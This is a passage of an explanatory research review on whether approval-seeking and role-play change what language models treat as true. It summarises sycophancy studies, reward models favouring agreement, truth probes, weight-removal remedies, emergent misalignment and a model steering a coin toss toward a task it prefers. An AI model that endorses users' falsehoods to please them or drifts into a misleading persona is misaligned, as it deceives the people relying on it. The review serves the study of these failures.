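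A habit of saying yes, or of overstating whatever a question mentions, explains most positive Skew scores at least as well as optimism does. But it can't explain everything in OptimismBench. In a small trial, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend not taking it. A habit of saying yes should make the two answers add up to more than 100. For six of the models the total was lower than 100, sometimes by more than 60 points. The models may be reluctant to recommend anything firmly, and that reluctance, like a habit of saying yes, has more to do with an assistant's manner than with its wants.

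The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the model copies patterns from human text. People tend to overestimate their own chances, and founders write more about start-ups than liquidators do, so a model that learned only to predict such text might be too hopeful about start-ups in general. Reversing the stakes would expose this error, because it would stay the same whichever side the model worked for. But human text also includes theatres' hopeful writing about their own bids and museums' doubts about those bids. A model could accurately imitate this difference, and the result would look exactly like wishful reasoning.

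An experimenter could get round this by changing what the model wants without changing the text. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B into choosing one task over another without changing the task descriptions. The experimenter would first need to check that similar steering also makes the model prefer one outcome of the bid. She could then steer the model while it reads a description of that outcome and see whether its forecast changes. But the preference probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones, so the steering might raise the forecast only by making the outcome look true, which would not show that a want had distorted it. To check for this, she would also have to steer along the model's truth direction and compare the results.

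## Whether agreeing with a user changes what the model treats as true

If post-training gives assistants any want at all, a likely one is for the user's approval, and it would matter most when the user is wrong. Factual sycophancy means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject, as when the assistant agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This could happen in three ways:

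- **Pleasing speech.** The model still treats Canberra as the capital, but says Sydney because the user will like that answer.
- **Excess updating.** The model takes the user's claim as evidence and gives it more weight than it deserves.
- **Approval-driven belief.** A drive for approval changes what the model treats as true, so it comes to treat Sydney as the capital.

Only approval-driven belief is a blurring of the attitudes, because there a want does the work of evidence. The accounts make different predictions about when the model should give in:

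| | The user will not see the answer | Someone else makes the claim | The source is more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing speech | The model answers "Canberra" again | Little effect | Little effect |
| Excess updating | No difference | The effect depends on how reliable that person seems | Larger effect |
| Approval-driven belief | Weaker effect, unless the drive has become a habit | Little effect | Little effect beyond ordinary updating |

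In the table, a model that only says it agrees to please the user looks much the same as one that comes to treat the user's claim as true because the user would approve. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to use the model's activations to determine whether it still treats the claim as false.

### How training rewards agreement

Models may learn to agree with users because agreement earns approval in the ratings that developers use in post-training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

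Developers usually train a reward model to predict such preferences, then use it to score the assistant's answers during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

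Their mathematics shows how training amplifies this. In a simplified case, every agreeing response has a reward that is higher by Δ than every correcting one. If the model agreed with probability p before training, afterwards it agrees with probability

p e^(βΔ) / (p e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With βΔ = 1, a model that agreed 20 per cent of the time now agrees 40 per cent of the time, but one that agreed 1 per cent of the time only reaches 2.7 per cent. A model that is already sure of its answer is therefore fairly safe. As a check, the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The more they sampled, the more often the winning response agreed with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and the less often it did so on the others.

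So preference training can reward agreement, though on most of these prompts it rewarded correction. But any of the three accounts could describe what a model learns from the reward. The model might learn to flatter, or to treat whatever users say as strong evidence. The raters may not want agreement for its own sake, since, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out, a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the wrong answer because it looks right.

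### Changing who makes the claim and who sees the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran nearly all the comparisons in the table on four recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible. The models could reply only with a letter, so they couldn't agree politely and then correct the user.

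A false claim swayed the models whether it came from the user or from someone else, but a user's "I believe the answer is B" had much less effect than the same claim from a professor, a textbook or several sources in agreement. The result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and a user's report that the tool had returned B swayed most models nearly as much. In another version, the prompt described a source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

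The researchers also had the user and another source support different wrong options. When models changed their answers, they favored the more trustworthy source's option over the user's, often by a large margin. If they had changed their answers mainly to please the user, they would have favored the user's option.

An unsupported claim had more effect when it was the user's own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. Excess updating explains this result less well than the others, and the difference might reflect approval-seeking. But a friend's view is also weaker evidence, because the user passes it on without endorsing it.

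To test whether the audience matters, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A side task showed that the models distinguished the two cases. They used what they had been told about the audience to choose between "SAFE", which earned a fixed number of points, and "RELAY", which earned points that counted only if the user received the reply.

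This is good evidence against the simplest kind of pleasing speech, in which a model adjusts its answer because the user is watching, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing that persists when nobody is watching. The prompt in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, so the user's approval could not affect it. A condition in which the user's rating sets the score would show how much approval contributes when it does count.

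The study's tests of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, pose a more serious difficulty for excess updating. In some prompts the user expressed only a wish, such as "I really want the answer to be B," which is no evidence that B is correct. Llama still switched from its correct answer 57.7 per cent of the time, about as often as when users stated a belief (57.4 per cent). Qwen did so 73.6 per cent of the time after a wish and 51.3 per cent after a belief.

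When the researchers told Llama to avoid being too agreeable and to check claims before accepting them, the rate for wishes fell to 4.3 per cent. When the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, the same instruction only lowered the rate from 89.7 to 79.2 per cent. Llama's response to wishes therefore looks more like compliance, which an instruction can easily stop, and its response to arguments looks more like updating. The paper doesn't report wish test results for the four larger models.

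### How much an assertion should count

To call an update excessive, one needs to know how far the claim should have moved the model. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own answer a probability p. A source that is right a fraction r of the time names the other answer. If the model is right, the source had a probability of 1 − r of doing so, and if the model is wrong, r. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its original answer should become

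p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The table gives other cases:

| The contrary source is right | Starting at 90% confidence | Starting at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
| 70% of the time | 79% | 98% |
| 90% of the time | 50% | 92% |
| 95% of the time | 32% | 84% |

The model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 90 per cent confident should therefore keep its answer, with less confidence, when a fairly reliable user objects, but switch when the source is right 95 per cent of the time. Adopting a wrong answer from a good textbook isn't necessarily a flaw, because the model has no way to identify it as one of the textbook's mistakes.

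The formula assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. A user who only repeats a claim adds no evidence. If the model counted each repetition as a new source that is right 70 per cent of the time, its confidence in its own answer would fall from 90 per cent to 79, then 62, then 41, and it would switch to the user's answer after the third repetition. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that plain repetition got models to adopt the user's answer 15.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than fallacies and emotional appeals did.

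The difficulty of checking a claim mattered much more in that study. All eight models almost always held on to well-established facts, but on puzzles they gave in more often when refuting the user's answer took more clues. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this pattern, since a model should be less confident of an answer that is hard to check, but the rule doesn't justify giving in because a user repeats a claim.

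Researchers have two ways of separating deference from sensible updating. *Pander Score* (2026) uses questions on which a user is very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, so any shift towards the user's view counts as deference. *BASIL* (2025) compares the model's updates with Bayes' rule. It finds that sycophancy increases the error of a model that already overreacts to evidence, but usually reduces the error of one that underreacts. For example, if a model should lower its estimate to 32 per cent but stops at 60, a tendency to agree with the user that pushed it down to 40 would make the estimate more accurate, even though agreeing with the user is a bad reason to change it.

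### Whether the correct answer stays readable

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that a model's activations still mark a user's false claim as false when the model agrees with it, as they should if sycophancy is only pleasing speech. In twelve open-weight models, many of the attention heads (the units that carry out attention within each layer) that responded most strongly to whether a plain statement was false were also among those that responded most strongly to whether a user was wrong. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging plain statements hardly changed (69 to 70 per cent).

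The heads evidently help the model to resist a mistaken user, but it is less clear that they signalled an error when the model agreed with one. Pandey compared average activations for prompts with mistaken and correct users, apparently without separating the cases where the model went on to agree. Since Gemma-2-2B resisted mistaken users 72 per cent of the time, the average could show a clear error signal even if the signal was weak in the other 28 per cent.

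Evidence from older models points the other way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, estimated which option Llama 3.1 8B would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. A preference for the correct option emerged at around layers 16 to 19 on a plain question, but no strong preference for it formed when the user had named a wrong option. This seems to count against the idea that the model still holds the correct belief when it agrees with the user. But this method measures which letter the model is about to output, and a model could represent an answer as false while preparing to give it.

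These older models also weighed evidence poorly. When a user named a wrong answer, seven of them agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and a user's claim to be a beginner or a professor changed each model's rate by less than 4.4 percentage points. The more recent models in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's study did respond to expertise, but the expert in that study was a third party rather than the user.

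The truth probes that Ying and colleagues trained worked well on sycophantic answers only if their training data included some. The activations must therefore contain something that distinguishes these answers from honest ones, but a probe trained on them may have learned to detect giving in to the user rather than falsehood. Post-training appears to make probes trained on other kinds of truth less accurate on sycophantic answers. They scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

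Models that reason in writing before they answer may come to side with the user during the reasoning, rather than deciding to flatter at the start and then writing reasons for it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to predict whether four such models would side with the user. Accuracy was only 55 to 68 per cent at the end of the prompt and rose by 8 to 18 points during the reasoning. By contrast, Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict a switch to a hinted answer before the reasoning began.

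None of this settles whether the model's belief changes. A better experiment would adapt the tour guide test, taking a truth score for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" before and after the user asserts it, and again after the user admits to having guessed. A score that stays low throughout would suggest that the model changed only what it said. A score that rises and then falls after the admission would suggest that the model had taken the user's claim as evidence. If the model believes whatever wins approval, the score should stay high after the admission as long as the user still seems to want that answer.

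### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish three modes of telling someone what they want to hear: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval by flattery, or to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, using a prompt for each mode and a neutral prompt in every situation. To isolate the effect of each mode, they subtracted the activations under the neutral prompt from those under that mode's prompt.

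The modes formed completely separate clusters in the activations, but a judge given only the responses identified the condition just 57.8 per cent of the time. In another test, which used no personality prompts and varied only the kind of social pressure, a probe still separated the modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

Activations from the neutral prompt were nearest to the conflict-avoiding ones in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, though the text it produced was more like the flattering responses. Jain and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model avoid conflict rather than seek approval.

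Another possible explanation is that the prompt to avoid conflict changed the model least. The judge recognised conflict-avoiding responses only 18.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among its five options. The clean separation is also less impressive because a probe can pick up differences in the wording of the prompts or situations. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found regularities in the text rather than anything like motives. Their experiment still shows that similar agreement can come with different internal states, at least in this one model. It doesn't include a mode in which the model is persuaded, so it can't measure how much sycophancy is excess updating.

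### Beliefs that should survive a challenge

People usually still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 after losing an argument with a sceptic. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models are similarly firm, using eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. The test covered five propositions: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain.

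Over 20 turns, a user appealed to each model's friendship, argued that its convictions were only statistics from its training data, and exploited whatever it conceded. The user never offered specific evidence against the true claim, but every model at some point endorsed the false one or suspended judgment. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it claimed that ships fade into haze instead of dipping below the horizon. The newer models resisted appeals to friendship better but still gave in to sceptical philosophical arguments.

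Under Bayes' rule, hardly any of this should have changed the models' beliefs. An argument that a model can't know anything applies equally to 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5, so it gives no reason to prefer 5. A model could have admitted that it couldn't answer the sceptic and still kept its belief, but according to Sokol and colleagues, none did so at the point where it gave in.

But the study's criterion for failure is easy to meet. Each dialogue was run five times, and a turn counted as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five runs, so each model had 100 chances to fail on each proposition. If a model gave way only 2 per cent of the time and the turns were independent, it would still fail at least once with a probability of 87 per cent. The turns were not independent, but the calculation shows that a single failure means little. The study also counted suspending judgment as a failure,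 not only endorsing the falsehood.

Sokol and colleagues don't claim to have measured belief, and they concede that the models may have been going along with the user or reasoning as if a supposition were true. Lampinen and colleagues found that the content of a long conversation can also shift truth readings. Asking the model a sincere question whose answer depends on the disputed fact would help. If a model has just called the Earth flat but still plans a flight from Sydney to Santiago as a route over a globe, it has probably changed only what it says.

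### What remedies cost

A model can avoid sycophancy by ignoring what anyone tells it. To see whether models do this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often each model adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often it adopted one from a credible source. On half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and was then given a claim supporting the correct answer.

| | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
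|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of the suggestions from credible sources, including good ones. The averages mix helpful and harmful claims, so they don't show which model was closer to the right amount of updating. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its first answers, in which case it should have updated less.

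Comparing a model with itself removes that difficulty. When the researchers used prompts or activation steering to make a model less sycophantic, it also followed credible sources less often. The two declines were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four recent models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

They then looked for a shared cause in the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of the sycophantic answer, using the score

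−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

Removing the chosen weights reduced Llama's rate of giving in on new questions from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent and Qwen's from 51.3 to 29.4. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and the models' general abilities remained largely intact. But claims from experts, textbooks and tools also lost influence, even though the researchers had not used such claims to choose the weights. The table shows how much a claim shifted the model's log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. A shift of 2.2 raises a probability p from 50 to 90 per cent.

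| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer, naming no other | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |

Removing the weights reduced Llama's response to users' false claims by about a third, but it reduced the response to sound corrections from reliable sources by more than half. The trade-off was better in Qwen, whose response fell by about a quarter for sound corrections and more than two fifths for users' false claims. Llama's response to doubts that named no alternative hardly weakened, so the removed weights may have served partly to pick up whichever option the prompt named, which would be a cruder process than weighing evidence.

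In a last test, the researchers again chose 1,000 weights, this time using only claims from reliable sources. These overlapped with the sycophancy weights by 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85 and 70 per cent, while weights chosen for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about 1 per cent. Sycophancy and useful updating on reliable claims therefore share some weights, but many are separate, and a remedy might be able to target those specific to sycophancy.

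Remedies can also make a model less accurate when nobody is pressing it. Llama's score on trivia questions fell from 62.4 to 37.2 per cent when it was told to check claims before agreeing, and to 21.6 per cent with steering.

Training can sharply reduce sycophancy. Pandey reports that the rate fell from 39 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model with new post-training. Most of the heads that responded to both false statements and mistaken users remained, so the training seems to have changed how the model uses the error signal, not whether it has one. But we can't tell from the low rate alone whether the newer model judges claims better or just resists users more, even when they are right.

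Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. In the earlier example, a penalty equal to the reward gap Δ would bring agreement back from 40 to 20 per cent. But the penalty is safe only where the developer knows that the user is wrong. If it applied to all agreement, it would also teach the model to resist users who are right.

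Reducing one kind of sycophancy may not reduce another. Removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validation of users' personal choices. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. The internal directions for the two were similar in Gemma-3-12B, with a cosine of 0.84, but nearly at right angles in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11). Steering Llama along both directions separately lowered its sycophancy on opinions to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a single combined direction.

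*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes a training reward that requires a model both to respond to evidence and to give the same answers with and without pressure. This guards against stubbornness better than penalising agreement does. But the study uses assertions of authority as pressure, and an authority's word is sometimes evidence. A model that is 90 per cent sure of an answer should change it if someone who is right 95 per cent of the time says the opposite. Developers therefore have to decide whose word should count as evidence, and how much, before they can train a model to resist mere pressure.

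## Whether playing a role changes what the model treats as true

A request to play Charles Darwin in 1882 gives a model no evidence except about what the user would like to read, whereas a user's mistaken claim is at least weak evidence. In character, a model will readily assert that light waves travel through the "luminiferous aether", a substance physicists no longer believe exists. If the model's truth score for that claim rises when it takes on the role, the rise can't be a sensible response to evidence.

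### Whose beliefs a probe would read

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot built on a base model is always playing a role. Before the conversation starts, the software gives the model a hidden text that describes an assistant, usually with some sample dialogue, and the model continues it like a script. The model doesn't commit to one character in advance. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. The chatbot never picks one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. In the same way, many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out.

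On this view, the characters have beliefs as characters in a play do, but the program that produces them has none. Suppose a model's training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model says France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say it is playing an honest, helpful person with the knowledge of 2018. A truth probe could at most detect what the current character takes to be true, so its reading should change whenever the character changes.

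Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between the program and its characters may start to break down after post-training. The persona selection model was developed for post-trained assistants, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how the underlying model relates to the Assistant. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is like an alien creature with aims of its own, and the Assistant is its mask. In between, one human-like persona may play another, as an actor plays Hamlet.

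They also discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. A truth probe might help tell these cases apart in a model. If the probe's score stays low while the model speaks as Darwin, something behind the character still treats the aether as false. A high score is harder to interpret, because the probe may be tracking only the character's views.

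### Conversations that reverse the readings

Lampinen and colleagues, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the score can follow the role. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply. A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave each answer a score φ. They summarised the scores as a margin:

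margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "No", and the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 instead. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers as truer than the correct ones.

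Telling the model that today is opposite day made the margin negative even for basic science. But following that instruction means giving wrong answers, so the probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day. They labelled the answers by their truth in both cases, so the probe had to score correct answers higher even when the instructions called for wrong ones.

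They then pasted ready-made conversations into the prompt as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. Even with the new probe, the margin turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic, while it stayed roughly the same for general questions. The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it got right:

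| Questions about | With no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The results on consciousness need caution because the scoring counts a denial of experience as correct, even though the true answers are disputed. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the model got all of them wrong after the conversation.

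The readings reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version and hardly appeared in the 4B version.

In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Both sides had almost the same transcript, so new evidence can't explain the swings. Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan, conclude that the model was playing a role and that its beliefs had not fundamentally changed. The swings suggest that the probe detects something about the current speaker.

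The opposite-day control rules out a probe that simply tracks the answer an instruction calls for, but the probe might still track whether an answer agrees with what the speaker has said before. In the chakra conversation, the chatbot had already argued for the claims that the questions were about. To check, one could also train the probe on conversations in which a chatbot argues for a falsehood, with the answers labeled by whether they are true, and then test it on a different falsehood.

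Explicit fiction had much less effect. The readings hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious, but still far less than after the conversations. The model seems to keep what it imagines separate from what it treats as true. But the stories are openly fictional, and the model also narrates them without speaking as one of the characters, so either difference from the conversations could explain the smaller effect.

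### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes when models played historical characters. They chose ten people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another model wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would probably have believed, such as the claim about the aether, and 120 that the character would have rejected, on similar topics. Since both sets are false, a general change in how the model treats falsehoods should affect them about equally.

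The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, as a check. The researchers induced the characters in four ways and added a fifth kind of training for comparison:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt gives the character's name, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples:** up to 32 questions and answers give facts from the character's life in the first person, without the name.
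- **Fine-tuning:** further training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview over its own out-of-character answers, then trains on descriptions of itself as that character.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broad bad conduct after narrow training. Here the training data was bad medical advice, and there was no historical character.

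When asked for its name, birthplace and similar details, Llama answered in character 100 per cent of the time with a system prompt and 98 per cent after fine-tuning, but only 50 per cent with 32 examples.

To see whether the model also treated the characters' beliefs as true, the researchers took truth scores at the end of each statement. They also tested behaviour by starting a conversation in which the model had already made a false claim. In one version the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

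| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, Llama could speak fluently as Darwin, but it treated the aether as hardly more real than before. It usually gave up its claim about the aether after one mild challenge, often without dropping the character. When challenged on true claims that the character would have accepted, it stood by them 65 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just quick to back down.

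The probe readings were also weakly related to behaviour. In the fine-tuned models, the chance of standing by a claim rose from about 7 per cent when its truth score was one standard deviation below average to 27 per cent when it was one standard deviation above. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 characters.

The three rises in truth score are less comparable than they appear in the table. The fine-tuning figure is the rise for falsehoods the character would have believed. The character training figure, +0.12, matches one given elsewhere in the paper for the rise for those falsehoods minus the rise for matched falsehoods, measured at layer 30. The researchers took the other measurements at layer 56, where this difference is +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for fine-tuning. Character training therefore still has the larger effect when both are measured in the same way.

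The size of character training's effect depends heavily on the probe. Probes retrained on each character-trained model give the difference of +0.20. The original model's probe and scale give +0.04. The original probe direction gives +0.39 when the scale is reset using the new model's averages for true and false statements. All three are positive, so character training probably made the model represent the characters' beliefs as more true, but it is hard to say by how much.

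The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. These two kinds of falsehood rose the most of the thirteen. Conspiracy theories rose by 0.16, endorsements of violence by 0.03 and plain factual errors by 0.01. The average rise across all thirteen was about 0.11.

By contrast, the 56 per cent covers all thirteen kinds. The misaligned models also stood by plain factual errors at high rates, although the truth scores for these errors had hardly changed, so their firmness is poor evidence of belief. The misaligned Llama stood by true statements only 35 per cent of the time, which simple stubbornness wouldn't explain but which would fit a character who likes misleading people.

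One such explanation is the persona selection model, in which training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that answer. Someone who gives harmful medical advice is more likely than most people to be malicious, and a malicious person may also deny atrocities. The truth scores would then have risen because the persona changed, and the scores of claims that the training never mentioned would move together.

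Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already play, while emergent misalignment goes deeper and partly reshapes the model's worldview. Marks and colleagues report that training a model to write insecure code makes it broadly misaligned, but not if the prompts openly ask for insecure code, since complying is then no evidence of bad character in the Assistant. Measuring truth scores after both kinds of training could help decide between this account and the persona account. If only training on unrequested insecure code raised the scores for atrocity denial, that would support the persona account. If both kinds did, the change would need some other explanation.

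### Why a "protection gap" of 0.9 is small

Sturgeon and colleagues also report "protection gaps" of +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.86 for prompting, which look enormous next to a rise of +0.05. The gap is

(change in score for falsehoods the character believed) − (change in score for matched falsehoods)

and these figures use raw probe scores, whereas the rises in the table use calibrated truth scores.

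The gap can be positive even when the character's beliefs move away from "true". In one comparison, at layer 30, a system prompt lowered the raw scores of those beliefs by 0.91 and of matched falsehoods by 1.88, which produced a gap of +0.97. The prompt also lowered the scores of plainly true statements, so a large part of the change had nothing to do with what the character believed.

Raw and calibrated scores are on very different scales. Giving 32 examples to Qwen 3 8B produced a gap of +1.18 in raw scores but only about +0.03 in calibrated ones.

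Part of the gap also appears for facts that are not about the character. At layer 30 of Llama, the raw gap was +0.88 for facts about the character's own life, +0.67 for facts about other characters' lives, and +0.33 for encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A conversation in the prompt was enough to reverse Gemma's readings about chakras, but telling Llama that it was Darwin hardly changed its readings about the aether. The studies differ in several ways:

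| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they read the activations | At "Yes" or "No", after a question | At the end of a full statement |
| Whose turn the text is in | The model's | The user's |
| Subject matter | Claims the conversation has just discussed | Beliefs of the period, mostly not discussed beforehand |
| How explicit the role is | The conversation drifts into it | A system prompt announces it, except when using examples |

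Subject matter seems the most likely explanation for the different results. In Gemma, the readings reversed only for topics under discussion and hardly changed for general facts. The historical statements resemble the general facts in that the model had not been arguing about them. If subject matter does explain the difference, the studies are compatible, and a role mainly changes the readings for claims the model has defended in that role.

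The measures also make similar changes look different. Lampinen and colleagues emphasise whether the wrong answer comes to score higher than the correct one, which takes only a small change if the two start close together. In an invented example, a correct answer has a calibrated truth score of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45. If each moves 0.06 towards the other, they end at 0.49 and 0.51, and the margin turns negative. In the fine-tuned Llama, the characters' false beliefs rose by 0.05, to an average of 0.43, while true statements from the period averaged 0.86. A change of about the same size would count as a reversal in one study and as a failure to believe in the other. Gemma got only 78 per cent of the chakra questions right to begin with, so some of its correct and wrong answers may have started close together.

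Where the activations are read could also matter. At "Yes", they may carry information about whether the answer suits the speaker, whereas at the end of a user's statement, nobody has yet asked the model to take a position.

Sturgeon and colleagues say that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn, even though Darwin's opinions matter more to what Darwin says than to what the user says.

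An experiment by Marks and colleagues also suggests that a persona can affect how a model completes the user's turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message announcing a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a task that Claude likes and tails to one that it dislikes. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, some of which swapped heads and tails, it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model was usually close to even. This looks like wishful prediction, though the model may have been steering the conversation towards its preferred task.

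Another possible explanation is how explicit the role is, because openly fictional stories had little effect on Gemma. A model that represents itself as an AI can easily identify "You are Charles Darwin" as a role, whereas the chakra conversation moves into one gradually. But the biographical examples didn't state a role explicitly either, and in Qwen their calibrated gap was about +0.03, as small as a system prompt's. Since examples often fail to induce the character at all, this result is at most weak evidence against the explanation.

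An experimenter could decide between these explanations by using one model and changing one thing at a time. She would first give it the Darwin prompt and take calibrated truth scores for two Victorian errors, the aether and the belief that foul air causes cholera. She would then add ten turns in which the model, as Darwin, argues for the aether but never mentions cholera. Next, she would run the same ten turns without the prompt or any mention of Darwin. Finally, she would present the argument as a story the user had asked for. Each time, she would read the activations at the end of the statement, in both the user's turn and the model's, and at "Yes".

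| If the cause is | She should find that |
|---|---|
| Arguing for the claim | The score for the aether rises after the ten turns, but the score for cholera does not |
| A role that nobody announces | The ten turns raise the score more without the Darwin prompt, and the story raises it least |
| Reading at the answer | Scores rise at "Yes" but not at the end of the statement |
| Speaking in the model's own turn | The same statement scores higher in the model's turn than in the user's |

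### Long contexts without a role

Models also change their positions when nobody has given them a character to play. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent after reading long political texts. The changes were smaller after the models researched a topic on the web, at 1.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 10.8 per cent for Grok 4.

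The researchers also set tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 per cent of cases after a debate, so the debate affected what it did as well as what it said. Under persuasion, stated positions changed early in the conversation, while choices kept changing as the conversation continued.

Many of these questions are about what people ought to do, and a good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind about that. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether the models treated any fact differently.

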